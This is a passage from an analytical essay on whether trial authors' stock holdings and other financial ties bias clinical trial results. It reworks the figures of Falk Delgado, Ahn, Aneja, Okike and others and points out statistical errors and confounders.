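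About 7% of arms qualified as sponsored only through conflict-of-interest statements. When Oostrom stopped counting these as sponsored, the estimated effect fell from 0.17 to 0.15. This difference of 0.02 is not a reliable measure of the effect of personal ties, because the standard error of each estimate is more than twice as large. Also, the narrower definition still includes trials with company employees among the authors, and employees often hold stock.

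When a company pays for a trial whose authors own its shares, the measured effect of sponsorship includes any bias from those shares, even if sponsorship is defined as payment alone. Oostrom's 49% is therefore best read as the effect of a company's whole involvement, including any bias from authors' shareholdings.

### Smaller effects in other trials

Cipriani and colleagues reached a different result with many of the same antidepressant trials. They found no substantial difference in response between industry-funded trials and others, although they warned that few trials had other funding and many did not disclose their funding. Two differences in method may explain much of the disagreement. A comparison of industry with non-industry trials can miss opposing biases, since a Wyeth trial biased toward Effexor and an Eli Lilly trial biased toward Prozac both count as industry-funded. Cipriani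 and colleagues also included 86 unpublished studies from registries and company websites, which should reduce a bias that comes mainly from missing trials.

They did find that a drug performed 1.18 times as well in head-to-head trials when it was the new treatment as when it was the older comparator. This novelty effect could be sponsorship bias, because the new drug's maker often runs the trial, or it could come from doctors' and patients' hopes for the new drug.

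More recent work covers many diseases. Researchers take meta-analyses that include both commercially funded trials and others, and divide the odds ratio from the commercial trials by the odds ratio from the rest. If a drug's odds ratio for death is 0.72 in commercial trials and 0.80 in the rest, the ratio is 0.90. A value below 1 means the treatment looks better in the commercial trials. Because each comparison is made within one meta-analysis, differences between diseases and types of treatment affect the result less.

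*Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) pooled eight studies of this kind, covering 2,725 trials. The overall ratio was 0.95, with an interval of 0.85 to 1.06, so there may be no effect. The ratio was 1.06 (0.95 to 1.17) in studies that looked only at whether a company had paid, and 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97) in studies that looked at whether the funder could influence the trial. At 0.88, a treatment that really cuts the odds of a bad outcome by 30% would appear to cut them by 38%. The difference between the two groups suggests that a company's control over a trial affects the results more than its funding does. Nejstgaard and colleagues planned this comparison in advance, which makes it more credible, but they say it needs confirmation.

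Members of the same group have also assembled COMFIT, a larger database of 4,936 trials. *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials* (Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues), an early report from that work, gives a ratio of 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96). That figure, which the researchers label preliminary, comes from only about a fifth of the database.

Results vary widely between individual fields. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates*, which covers cardiovascular trials, found a ratio of 1.01, but 88% of the trials had industry funding, which left few others for comparison. *Sponsorship Bias in Clinical Trials in the Dental Application of Probiotics*, which covers just 48 trials, reports effects 0.6 standard deviations larger in those at high risk of sponsorship bias.

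### Animal studies of statins

In one well-known case, studies without industry funding reported larger effects. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* (Krauth, Anglemyer and colleagues, 2014) collected 63 animal studies of statins, cholesterol-lowering drugs, as a treatment for clogged arteries, and could pool 49 of them. Statins reduced arterial disease by 1.99 standard deviations in studies with only non-industry funding and by 0.73 in studies with some industry funding.

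Industry-funded studies favoured the statin less often in their numerical results but more often in their written conclusions. The results favoured it in 9 of the 17 industry-funded studies with numerical results, compared with 18 of 25 studies with other funding. The conclusions favoured it in 18 of all 19 industry-funded studies and in 21 of the 28 others. With so few studies, chance could explain either difference, but the mismatch between results and conclusions resembles what Lundh and colleagues found in research on people.

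Krauth and colleagues suggest that a drug company has reason to be cautious at this stage, because an inflated result in rabbits could lead it to spend heavily on human trials of a drug that doesn't work. Academics don't pay for those trials, and a striking result helps them publish. *Industry sponsorship and publication bias among animal studies* (Anglemyer, Krauth and Bero, 2015) tested part of this explanation and found clearer signs of publication bias in the studies without industry funding. After a statistical adjustment for apparently missing studies, the non-industry effect shrank from 1.99 to 1.25 and the industry effect from 0.73 to 0.58, closing about half of the gap. In animal studies of statins and bone, the effects with and without industry funding did not differ significantly, but only six of those studies had industry money.

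Industry was the only funder of just three of the 63 statin studies, and only one study disclosed an author's financial conflict, so these studies cannot show how shareholders behave. Still, the explanation from incentives implies that a company and its shareholders can want different results from the same experiment. A company that must pay for the next trial benefits from an accurate result in animals. A scientist who plans to sell shares before that trial begins would gain more from an exaggerated one.

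## A study of 509 trials that separated stock from other ties

Researchers can separate a shareholder's influence from a sponsor's only in trials where they know both who paid and who held stock. Alberto and Anna Falk Delgado, of Uppsala University and the Karolinska Institute in Sweden, assembled 509 such trials. In 2017 they reported that, after adjustment for funding and other ties, the odds of a favourable result were about 3.5 times as high when an author declared stock in the funding company. An association this strong is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is much less clear that the stock caused it.

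### How the researchers chose and coded the trials

A librarian searched the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet* and *JAMA* for randomised trials published between January 2013 and 23 September 2015. From the 1,149 results, Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado kept the 509 trials that compared exactly two groups of patients side by side and had a yes-or-no primary outcome, such as whether a patient had a heart attack, rather than a measurement on a scale, such as blood pressure. Non-profit organisations alone funded 244 of these trials, companies alone funded 148, and both funded the other 117.

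The information on ties came from the trial authors' own disclosures. Since 2009 medical journals have had a standard form with separate entries for grants, personal fees, patents, royalties, stock and employment, among other things. A trial counted as having a tie if any author declared it, however small that author's role.

Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado defined a favourable result in the usual way, as a significant difference in favour of the new treatment on the primary outcome. They describe no exception for trials that aimed only to show that a drug is no worse than a rival, so a success in such a trial would count as unfavourable.

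Alberto Falk Delgado coded every trial's outcome before looking at its funding or its authors' ties, and then coded the funding and ties without seeing the outcomes. Anna Falk Delgado checked all the data. Alberto could have remembered some of the trials from the first round, but this seems unlikely to have caused a large error, because the outcome he coded was whether a difference was statistically significant.

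### The association before and after adjustment

Authors declared stock in 81 trials, of which 61 (75%) had favourable results. Among the 428 trials with no declared stock, 172 (40%) did. The unadjusted odds ratio is therefore

(61 ÷ 20) ÷ (172 ÷ 256) = 4.54

A favourable result was 1.9 times as common in the shareholders' trials (75% ÷ 40%).

Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado then tested stock and ten other factors, first one at a time and then together in a logistic regression. They dropped royalties and licensed patents before the regression because neither had shown much association with results, which left stock and eight other factors. The table shows all of these except mixed funding, which has a separate problem.

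| Factor | Trials | Favourable | Odds ratio alone | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | 81 | 75% | 4.54 | 3.53 (1.59 to 7.86) |
| Employment | 126 | 65% | 2.86 | 0.79 (0.32 to 1.96) |
| Grants | 182 | 57% | 2.05 | 1.35 (0.74 to 2.45) |
| Personal fees | 200 | 55% | 1.85 | 0.89 (0.48 to 1.64) |
| Financial support | 110 | 54% | 1.50 | 0.63 (0.36 to 1.11) |
| Pending patent | 16 | 63% | 2.02 | 1.94 (0.52 to 7.30) |
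| Issued patent | 15 | 67% | 2.43 | 0.78 (0.19 to 3.25) |
| Other ties | 99 | 67% | 2.91 | 1.51 (0.74 to 3.09) |
| Company funding only | 148 | 63% | 2.74 | 1.02 (0.57 to 1.82) |

Only stock still had a significant association after adjustment, and luck is a poor explanation for it. Testing eleven factors gives a fair chance of at least one false positive, but the interval for stock implies a p-value of about 0.002, which passes even a strict correction for eleven tests (0.05 ÷ 11 = 0.0045).

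The other ties may still matter. The interval for employment runs from 0.32 to 1.96, so the data are compatible with employees' trials having anywhere from a third to nearly twice the odds of a favourable result. The patent estimates rest on 15 or 16 trials each and are almost uninformative.

Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado also ran two checks on the regression, but neither is very reassuring. A goodness-of-fit test showed that the predicted rates of favourable results were close to the actual ones, but a model can predict well and still misattribute one factor's effect to another. They also tested whether the association with stock differed between types of funding and found no such interaction. This test had almost no data, since no non-profit trial and only seven mixed-funding trials had a shareholder.

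### Stock within company-funded trials

A simpler way to account for funding is to look only at the 148 trials that a company fully funded. Half of them, 74, had a shareholder among their authors. The printed tables don't give the number of favourable results in each half, but they do limit what it can be.

Of the 81 trials with a shareholder, 61 were favourable. Seven of the 81 had mixed funding, and companies alone funded the other 74. Between 54 and 61 of those 74 were favourable, depending on how many of the seven mixed-funded trials were. Companies alone funded 93 favourable trials in total, so 32 to 39 of these had no shareholder.

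| Favourable among the seven mixed-funding trials | Company-funded, with a shareholder | Company-funded, no shareholder | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 54 of 74 (73%) | 39 of 74 (53%) | 2.4 |
| 5 | 56 of 74 (76%) | 37 of 74 (50%) | 3.1 |
| 3 | 58 of 74 (78%) | 35 of 74 (47%) | 4.0 |
| 0 | 61 of 74 (82%) | 32 of 74 (43%) | 6.2 |

The middle rows are the most likely, because five favourable results out of seven is close to the 75% rate for all trials with a shareholder, and three out of seven is close to the 40% rate for all trials with mixed funding. Even the lowest possible odds ratio, 2.4, has a 95% interval of about 1.2 to 4.8, which excludes 1. Funding therefore can't explain the whole association, unlike in the earlier invented example of confounding. This comparison doesn't adjust for employment, fees or anything else.

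Results were favourable in 38% of non-profit trials, 43% to 53% of company-funded trials without an author who declared stock, and 73% to 82% of company-funded trials with one. Most of the gap between company-funded and non-profit trials in this sample therefore comes from the half of company-funded trials in which an author declared stock. One possible reason is that stock biases results. Another is that authors with stock tend to appear on the trials that companies control most closely or expect most from.

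### Errors in the funding figures

The paper's table of unadjusted results gives an odds ratio of 2.51 (1.53 to 4.14) for mixed funding, with non-profit funding as the reference. This cannot be right. The table's own counts are 47 favourable results in 117 mixed-funding trials (40%) and 93 in 244 non-profit trials (38%), which are nearly the same rate:

(47 ÷ 70) ÷ (93 ÷ 151) = 1.09

The interval around 1.09 runs from about 0.69 to 1.71. The printed figures instead fit the comparison between company-funded and mixed-funding trials, for which the counts give an odds ratio of 2.52 and an interval of 1.53 to 4.14. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado repeat the mistake in their discussion, where they list mixed funding among the factors with a significant association before adjustment.

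The adjusted funding figures may also be mislabelled. Company-funded trials overlap heavily with grants, fees, employment and stock, so adjusting for those ties should make the estimate for company funding much less certain. Mixed-funding trials overlap with them less, yet in the table the interval for mixed funding (0.63, from 0.27 to 1.45) is proportionally wider than the one for company funding (1.02, from 0.57 to 1.82). The intervals would make more sense with the two labels switched, but the printed figures cannot prove a labelling error.

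There is also a discrepancy in the catch-all category of "other" ties, which covers 75 trials in one table and 99 in another.

These errors do not affect the unadjusted odds ratio for stock, which matches its counts. A mislabelled funding category would not affect the adjusted odds ratio either, because the estimate for stock is the same whichever type of funding is the reference. Miscounting the "other" ties could change the adjusted odds ratio if the wrong count went into the regression, though probably not by much. The errors show that nobody involved in publishing the paper recalculated the odds ratios from the counts beside them.

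### The overlap between stock and employment

Company employees were authors on 113 of the 148 company-funded trials (76%). Only 35 trials had no employee author, so at least 39 of the 74 trials with a shareholder author also had an employee author. The overlap is probably larger, because companies often pay their staff partly in stock. *The Measurement Performance of the Parkinson's Disease Activities of Daily Living*, for example, had two authors whom Pfizer paid partly in stock.

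Only 35 company-funded trials had no employee among their authors, so any evidence from trials with a shareholder but no employee must come from those 35 or from the seven mixed-funding trials. About half of the 35 would have had a shareholder if stock and employment were unrelated, but hardly any would if nearly all the shareholders were employees. The regression also draws on at least 39 trials with an employee and no declared stock. But some of those employees may have owned stock and declared only their employment, which would put their trials in the wrong group.

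This overlap makes the estimate for stock less precise. The top of its 95% interval was about three times the bottom before adjustment (2.64 to 7.80) and about five times the bottom after adjustment (1.59 to 7.86). The overlap also links the estimates for stock and employment, because when two factors usually occur together, an overestimate for one tends to come with an underestimate for the other. The regression gives 3.53 for stock and 0.79 for employment. The second figure implies that an employee without stock makes a favourable result slightly less likely, which would be odd. The combined figure for a trial with both, 3.53 × 0.79 or about 2.8, is more plausible than the separate estimates.

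The overlap also means that the typical shareholder in this sample was probably a company scientist with a stock plan, not a professor who had invested in a start-up. Even without stock, a company scientist has a salary, a boss and a career that depend on the product. So it would be risky to apply the 3.53 to a university researcher who owns shares but has no other connection to the company.

Company scientists are rarely first authors, but they often have access to the data. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, only 27 of 600 trials had a first author from industry, while industry statisticians helped analyze 280 and were the only analysts of 125. An employee with stock could therefore influence a result without being the lead investigator. The study of 509 trials was meant to test whether stock adds anything to the employer's influence,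 but few of its trials could be used to do so.

### Differences between the trials

Shareholders may have worked on different kinds of trial from other researchers, and even a perfect separation of stock from employment would not rule this out. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado (2017), in *The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials*, analysed the same 509 trials and recorded several features that their regression for stock left out. Drugs were the treatment in 80% of the company-funded trials and 38% of the non-profit ones. Non-profit organisations funded nearly all of the trials of behavioural treatments.

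The gap between company-funded and non-profit-funded drug trials also depended on the outcome measured. The trials' odds ratios measure how well a treatment appeared to work by comparing patients who received it with a control group. For surrogate outcomes, such as scans and laboratory tests, the average odds ratio for benefit was 4.10 with company funding and 1.66 with non-profit funding. For outcomes that patients would notice, such as strokes or deaths, the figures were 1.55 and 1.29. The companion paper treats this smaller gap as no difference, but the intervals, 1.43 to 1.67 and 1.18 to 1.43, overlap only at 1.43, which usually indicates a real difference.

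If trials with a shareholder were more often drug trials with surrogate outcomes, some of the association with stock would be due to those features. Trial size could also explain some of it, because a larger trial is more likely to find a significant difference when a drug has a modest benefit. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado had collected all of this information but unfortunately did not add it to the regression for stock. However, adjusting for the type of outcome could have hidden any influence that shareholders had on the choice of outcome.

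A drug's prospects are harder to measure. Companies could produce the association by putting their own scientists on the trials they consider most promising. A company may also pay a university team to test an old drug on a new disease, with no company scientists among the authors and less reason to expect success.

Journals' choices about which trials to publish could add to this. Suppose that companies run 100 trials with a shareholder and 100 without, and that half of each succeed. The trials with a shareholder are the first big trials of new drugs, which leading journals may publish mainly when the drug works, so they publish 30 of the 50 successes and 10 of the 50 failures. The other trials test drugs that doctors already use, so both results are of interest, and the journals publish 20 successes and 20 failures. The published results would then be favourable in 75% of the trials with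 a shareholder and 50% of the others, an odds ratio of 3, although stock made no difference to any trial. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado acknowledge a related problem, that company trials in prominent journals may often be the first major trials of a new treatment, and that early positive trials tend to show larger effects than later ones.

Stock might also be a sign of how much control the company had over a trial. In the studies that Nejstgaard and colleagues pooled, control seemed to matter more than payment. "Company-funded" here covers trials with anywhere from very little company control to a lot. In the companion paper, free drugs count as funding, so a hospital's own trial that used pills supplied by a company, with no contribution from a non-profit organisation, went into the same category as a trial that the company designed, ran and analysed.

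A single hidden factor of this kind would need a strong effect to explain the whole association. Suppose that 80% of trials under a company's close control have favourable results, compared with 40% of the rest. If companies closely controlled 90% of the trials with a shareholder and 30% of those without, the rates of favourable results would be 76% and 52%, close to those observed. These assumed differences are large, and the regression already adjusts for whether any author was an employee, which should capture some of the variation in control. But several weaker factors could together produce the same association, and most of the ones described here would affect the results in the same direction.

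The size of the association is a reason to doubt that it is all due to stock. Among company-funded trials, the rate of favourable results was 20 to 39 percentage points higher when an author held stock. Oostrom compared trials of the same psychiatric drugs with and without a sponsor, and found that the company's whole involvement made a statistically significant result in its drug's favour about 10 points more likely. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Oostrom's trials covered one branch of medicine and had a lower rate of significant results overall. Still, it would be surprising if an author's stock had two to four times the effect of the company's money, staff and choice of which trials to publish combined. The most obvious difference between the studies is that Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado didn't compare trials of the same drugs.

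### Undeclared and late-acquired stock

The study could count only the stock that authors chose to declare. Researchers who check disclosures against other records find many gaps. *Discordant financial conflicts of interest disclosures* cites an analysis in which 32% of 344 American cancer doctors had not fully disclosed payments from the company whose drug they tested. In *Disclosure of Conflict of Interest at a Professional Surgical Society Annual Meeting*, 37 of the 73 authors with significant potential conflicts had not declared them. Those figures mostly concern payments, and nobody knows whether people are more or less likely to disclose stock.

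Undeclared stock would make the study underestimate the association if the omissions were unrelated to trial results, but overestimate it if authors declared stock more fully after successful trials. A company about to seek approval for a drug expects regulators to examine its trials and may press every author for a complete declaration. It has less reason to do so after a failed trial. No one has shown that this happens, but it would create an association between declared stock and favourable results.

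Reverse causation is also possible. Authors disclose their ties on the form when they submit the manuscript, after they know the result, so some may have joined the company or received stock because the trial succeeded. This is unlikely for most long-serving employees, but the data cannot rule it out for the rest.

### Comparable studies before and since

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication by late 2026. The closest study is an earlier one by Okike, Kocher and colleagues, which examined presentations of orthopaedic research and also distinguished between types of tie. Surgeons graded the findings in 519 abstracts from the 2001 and 2002 meetings of an American professional society. Royalties, stock options, and employment or consultancy with a company were each associated with a higher likelihood of reporting positive findings. After adjustment, the associations with royalties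 (p = 0.002) and employment or consultancy (p = 0.038) remained significant, but the association with stock options did not.

This is nearly the reverse of the Swedish result, in which stock remained significant after adjustment and employment did not. The two studies differ in many ways. Okike and colleagues put employees and consultants in one category, and a conference abstract is much looser evidence than a trial's primary outcome. Only eight of the 509 trials had an author who declared royalties, which was too few to study. But when ties overlap as much as these do, even small differences between samples can affect which tie has a significant coefficient. Aneja and colleagues had found no link between stock and results in cardiovascular trials. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado suggest this may be because authors disclosed less at the time.

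Newer research has mostly measured employment without measuring stock. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials* includes 409 trials with some industry funding. The conclusions favoured the sponsor in 301 of the 329 trials with an industry author (91%) and 63 of the 80 without one (79%), an odds ratio of 2.9 (confidence interval 1.5 to 5.6). In the 509 trials, employment had almost the same odds ratio before adjustment, 2.86, but it fell to 0.79 once the regression included stock and the other ties. The 2.9 could therefore reflect industry authors' stock, their employers' control of the trials, or the quality of the drugs.

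*Under the influence* (Chapman, 2025) describes a much larger survey, in which researchers at Ohio State University used AI to extract the disclosures from more than 2,000 cancer trials. Between 31% and 38% of the trials in each five-year period had a company employee among the authors. The survey measured how common such ties were, but not whether trials with them had better results, which its investigators suggested as a subject for future research. The same method could collect stock disclosures from thousands of trials, enough to compare trials of the same drug with and without a shareholder among the authors. The 2025 reporting guideline from Hopewell and colleagues should help with this, because it lists stock and options among the financial ties that trial authors may need to disclose. But a statement that an author "owns stock" would still leave out how much they own and when they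 got it.

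## Four other studies of authors' financial ties and why they disagree

The study of 509 trials was unusual in estimating an association for stock separately from other financial ties. Most researchers have examined whether trials have better results when an author has any personal financial tie to a company. Two such studies found a clear association, and a larger one found none. A study of orthopaedic research looked at stock options separately, but problems with its numbers make the result hard to interpret.

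### Lead investigators of drug trials

Ahn, Woodbridge and colleagues (2017), in *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes*, randomly sampled 195 drug trials published in clinical journals in 2013. They looked only at the first and last authors, who usually make the main decisions about a study. They counted a trial as having a financial tie if the drug's manufacturer had paid either of these authors directly. Consulting and speaking fees, travel costs, employment, stock and patents related to the trial all counted. They excluded research grants because these go to institutions.

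Results were positive in 103 of the 132 trials with a tie (78%) and in 33 of the 63 without one (52%), an odds ratio of 3.23. Adjusting for industry funding raised the odds ratio slightly, to 3.57 (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 7.7), so funding did not produce the association. Ahn and colleagues then adjusted for about ten other features, including sample size, comparator and type of outcome, and the odds ratio was still 3.37 (1.4 to 7.9). But their study, like the study of 509 trials, did not compare trials of the same drug, and a company may hire the best-known experts for the drugs it considers most promising.

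Some of the trials had investigators with financial ties but no industry funding, which gives a rare chance to examine personal ties without sponsorship. For ties that the investigators themselves reported, the odds ratio was 3.36 (1.2 to 9.8) in industry-funded trials and 2.53 (0.42 to 15) in the others. The second interval is compatible with a strong association or none. It is so wide because only about 19 of the 60 trials without industry funding had an investigator with any financial tie.

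Ahn and colleagues used a generous definition of a positive result for trials meant to show only that a drug is no worse than a rival. They counted any result that was not significantly worse as positive, so a trial could qualify just by being too small to detect a difference. Financial ties were also more common in these trials (95%, against 64% in the rest). The problem is probably minor, since these trials were only about a tenth of the sample and the fuller adjustment took the type of trial into account.

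Ahn and colleagues did not estimate an odds ratio for stock alone. Of the 397 lead investigators, 41 (10%) held stock, 156 had consulting or advisory payments, 81 had speaking fees and 52 were employees. Another 81 had unspecified ties, some of which may have been stock. The 231 investigators with ties averaged more than two kinds each, so it would have been hard to separate the effects of each kind even with a much larger sample.

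Investigators can make a failed trial look successful by changing the primary outcome after seeing the data. If a drug lowers blood pressure but fails to prevent heart attacks, for example, they can present blood pressure as the main outcome. In 2018 Christopher Jones and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the original study, looked for such switches in 192 of the 195 trials by comparing each published report with the trial's entry in a public registry. Only 76 trials (40%) had registered a clear primary outcome by about the start of enrolment and then reported the same one. The odds of doing so were 2.12 times as high for trials with financial ties as for trials without, after adjustment for start date and sample size, with an interval of 0.998 to 4.50.

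Most of the trials that failed the test had registered late or vaguely. About 100 trials had registered a clear outcome in time, and roughly three quarters of those reported it faithfully. *Outcome switching in randomized controlled oncology trials reporting on surrogate endpoints* reports a similar pattern in cancer trials. Authors' ties had no clear association with switching (adjusted odds ratio 1.22, interval 0.41 to 3.65), and company-funded trials had much lower odds of a switch than trials with non-profit funding (odds ratio 0.22, interval 0.07 to 0.74). Outcome switching therefore probably doesn't explain why trials with ties succeed more often. Other possible explanations include weak comparators, unpublished failures and better drugs, none of which this kind of check can detect.

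### Cardiovascular trials in three journals

Ashish Aneja and colleagues (2013) examined 550 cardiovascular trials published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet* and *JAMA* between January 2000 and April 2008. They counted a trial as having a financial tie if an author declared stock, employment, consulting or a place on a speakers' bureau (the list of doctors a company pays to give talks). Research funding alone did not count.

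Results were favourable in 60.5% of the 281 trials with ties and 59.5% of the 269 without them. The odds ratio is 1.04, and the counts imply a 95% confidence interval of about 0.74 to 1.47. A true odds ratio of 3, or even 2, would have been very unlikely to produce these figures, so the null result is not due to a small sample. Adjusting for funding, trial registration, type of treatment and other factors did not change the conclusion.

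There is less evidence about stock in particular. Cardiovascular News' *Self-declared financial conflicts of interest do not seem to affect results* reports that the proportion of favourable results was similar whether authors owned stock, had other financial interests or had none. This is evidence against a very large association between stock ownership and favourable results. But each type of tie covers only some of the 281 trials, and a moderate difference can go undetected in a small subgroup.

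Aneja and colleagues also found no association between trials' results and their source of funding, although industry alone funded nearly half of the trials. Most other research has found such an association, so something about this set of trials may have hidden or removed the usual link between results and both sponsorship and authors' financial ties.

### Stock options in orthopaedic research

Okike and colleagues studied talks from meetings of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. All 29 abstracts whose authors declared stock options had positive findings, yet the association between stock options and positive findings was not significant after adjustment. The reason may be purely technical, so the result does not necessarily mean that other ties explained the association.

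Logistic regression estimates how much a tie multiplies the odds of a positive finding. With 29 positive abstracts and none that were neutral or negative, the odds are 29 ÷ 0, which has no finite value. Every increase in the coefficient fits the data slightly better, so there is no best value. Most software eventually stops at a large coefficient with an even larger standard error. The usual significance test divides the coefficient by its standard error, which gives a result close to zero and a p-value near 1. A tie found only with positive findings then appears to have no association with them.

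Statisticians can avoid this with methods such as exact logistic regression or a penalty that keeps the coefficient finite. In their abstract, Okike and colleagues describe their method only as a multivariate analysis. If they used ordinary logistic regression, stock's absence from the list of significant predictors is almost no evidence about stock. If they used one of the alternatives, its absence could mean that the same surgeons also had royalties or consultancies, which accounted for the pattern.

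A crude repair is to add 0.5 to each of the four counts, which gives

(29.5 ÷ 0.5) ÷ (394.5 ÷ 71.5) = 10.7

The interval is about 0.6 to 177, so the data are compatible with a slight negative association or a very large positive one. At the rate for authors without stock options, about four of the 29 abstracts would have lacked a positive finding. None did, and the whole association comes from that difference of about four abstracts. The evidence on royalties is not much stronger, because only one of the 61 abstracts with royalties lacked a positive finding.

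The abstract also contains an inconsistency. It divides 494 of the 519 presentations in four ways, by type of tie:

| Type of tie | Positive with the tie | Positive without it | Total positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royalties | 60 of 61 | 381 of 433 | 441 |
| Stock options | 29 of 29 | 394 of 465 | 423 |
| Employment or consultancy | 91 of 93 | 357 of 401 | 448 |
| Research or institutional funding | 143 of 153 | 313 of 341 | 456 |

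If every row covers the same 494 presentations, the total should be the same in each. The four totals also all differ from the overall figure of 436 positive findings among all 519.

This matters most for stock options, which have the lowest total and therefore the comparison group with the lowest share of positive findings. If the total was 423, then 85% of the abstracts without stock options were positive, and a simple chi-squared test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.02. If it was 456, then 92% were positive, and the p-value is about 0.11. So even before any adjustment, it is unclear whether the association with stock options was statistically significant.

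### Papers from 2001 and later reviews of surgery

In *Relationship between Conflicts of Interest and Research Results* (2004), Friedman and Richter examined all 398 original papers that the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published in 2001. Between 17% and 33% of the papers had an author with a conflict of interest, depending on which of three definitions they used. Under the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' definition, treatment studies with a conflict were more likely to report positive findings (adjusted odds ratio 2.35, confidence interval 1.08 to 5.09). For drug studies, the ratio was 2.64 (1.09 to 6.39).

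They adjusted for sample size, study design and the main authors' country, but not for funding, so sponsorship may explain part of the association. They also gave no separate result for stock.

The most recent study, *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Guimarães, Santos and colleagues, 2026), found no association between declared conflicts and favourable results. It reviewed 178 trials of hand, wrist, elbow and nerve surgery from 2013 to 2023. The primary outcome was favourable in 25 of the 63 trials with a declared conflict (40%) and 43 of the 115 without one (37%). Favourable conclusions were somewhat more common with a conflict (57% against 49%), but chance could easily explain that gap. The abstract gives the wrong figures for the main comparison, including a p-value of 0.503 that belongs to a comparison of funding sources. The correct p-value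 is 0.764.

These trials are a poor test of company ties. More than half had no funding, and only two of those declared a conflict. Of the 32 trials with industry funding, 30 declared a conflict, leaving only two without one for comparison. Of the 44 trials with other funding, such as government or university money, 31 also declared a conflict. Guimarães and colleagues count research grants as financial conflicts, so some of these conflicts may have been ordinary grants that did not come from a company. The review does not report stock ownership separately from other conflicts.

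A review of another branch of orthopaedics found the opposite. Healio's *Financial conflicts, industry funding associated with favorable conclusions in TJA studies* (2024) describes a review of 43 articles about technology for joint replacement. The conclusions favoured the technology in 26 of the 33 articles with a conflicted author (79%) and, by subtraction, in three of the ten without one. The odds ratio is about 8.7, but because only ten articles had no conflicted author, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 1.8 to 42. The review measured authors' conclusions, which are easier for them to slant than trial results.

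### Ceiling effects

The unadjusted figures from these studies are far apart:

| Study | Favourable with a tie | Favourable without | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahn and colleagues, drug trials | 78% of 132 | 52% of 63 | 3.2 (1.7 to 6.1) |
| Aneja and colleagues, cardiovascular trials | 60.5% of 281 | 59.5% of 269 | 1.0 (0.7 to 1.5) |
| Okike and colleagues, stock options only | 100% of 29 | 85% of 465 | no finite value |
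| Guimarães and colleagues, hand surgery | 40% of 63 | 37% of 115 | 1.1 (0.6 to 2.1) |
| Healio, conclusions on joint replacement | 79% of 33 | 30% of 10 | 8.7 (1.8 to 42) |

Positive abstracts were so common in orthopaedic talks that financial ties could raise the rate only slightly. If 85% of abstracts are positive without a tie, a tie can raise the rate to 100% at most, which is a risk ratio of 1.18. Okike and colleagues reported a ratio of 1.2 for stock options, which is small but as high as it could have been.

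Okike and colleagues later found that *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery* accepted positive and non-positive studies at similar rates. They suspected that investigators were largely responsible for the shortage of non-positive orthopaedic research. If surgeons with and without company ties both tend to withhold disappointing studies, comparing the studies they present will understate any difference between the two groups.

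A ceiling effect can't explain the other null results, though. About 40% of the cardiovascular trials and 60% of the hand surgery trials had unfavourable outcomes, so trials with ties could have had favourable outcomes much more often than trials without them.

### Undeclared ties

All of these studies except Ahn and colleagues' appear to have relied on what authors declared, and authors leave a lot out. In *Accuracy of conflict-of-interest disclosures reported by physicians*, a study of a large orthopaedic meeting, physicians had disclosed 79% of the payments directly related to their presentations and 50% of those indirectly related. Not all the omissions were deliberate, since some physicians said they had misunderstood the requirements or that the organisers had left a disclosure out of the programme.

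Disclosure problems have continued. Bovonratwet, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Contemporary Analysis of Inconsistencies Between Physician-reported Disclosures at the AAOS Annual Meeting*, checked 1,380 authors at the 2019 meeting of the academy that Okike and colleagues had studied. For 482 of them (35%), the disclosures did not match Open Payments, a US government database of what companies pay doctors. *Potential conflict of interest of SAGES annual meeting presentations* covers another surgical society's meetings in 2023 and 2024. About half of the roughly 165 authors with a significant conflict declared nothing. The paper gives a lower figure, 12%, because it counts all authors, most of whom had no significant conflict to declare.

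Ahn and colleagues searched for undeclared ties in other publications, Google results, a database of drug-company payments and US patent records. Of the 186 lead investigators who had declared that they had no tie, 34 (18%) turned out to have one. Counting these ties raised the adjusted odds ratio from 2.94 to 3.57. This would be expected if hidden ties had made the two groups of trials look more alike, but the intervals overlap so much that the difference could be due to chance.

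Michael Farkouh, who worked on the cardiovascular study, told Cardiovascular News that "we are limited by what authors actually report". Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado also suspect poor disclosure. They point out that 99% of the company-funded trials in their sample reported a conflict, compared with 75% in the earlier cardiovascular sample. Part of that gap exists because they counted research grants and Aneja and colleagues did not.

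Ordinary forgetfulness or evasion is not enough to explain the cardiovascular result, however. Suppose that trials with no tie at all were favourable only 40% of the time, and that trials with hidden ties were favourable 60.5% of the time, like those with declared ones. For the 269 trials without a declared tie to reach 59.5%, about 95% of them would need to have had a hidden tie:

0.95 × 60.5% + 0.05 × 40% = 59.5%

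If hidden ties occurred at the 18% rate that Ahn and colleagues found, they would have raised the rate in this group from 40% to only about 44%. Under-disclosure could have concealed a large association only if the authors with the most favourable results were also the ones who hid their ties, which is possible but which nobody has shown.

### Field and comparison group

Lundh and Bero attribute the conflict between the studies to the overlap between authors' ties and industry funding, but that doesn't explain much here either. If company-funded trials get more favorable results and their authors have more ties, the overlap should create an association between ties and results, not remove one.

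The cardiovascular study and the later study of 509 trials used the same three journals, and their results differ mainly for trials without ties. Trials with ties had favourable results at broadly similar rates, 60.5% in the cardiovascular study and from 55% (personal fees) to 75% (stock) in the later one. But 59.5% of the cardiovascular trials without ties had favourable results, compared with only 38% of the non-profit trials in the later study. These figures don't explain why the rate was so high for cardiovascular trials without ties.

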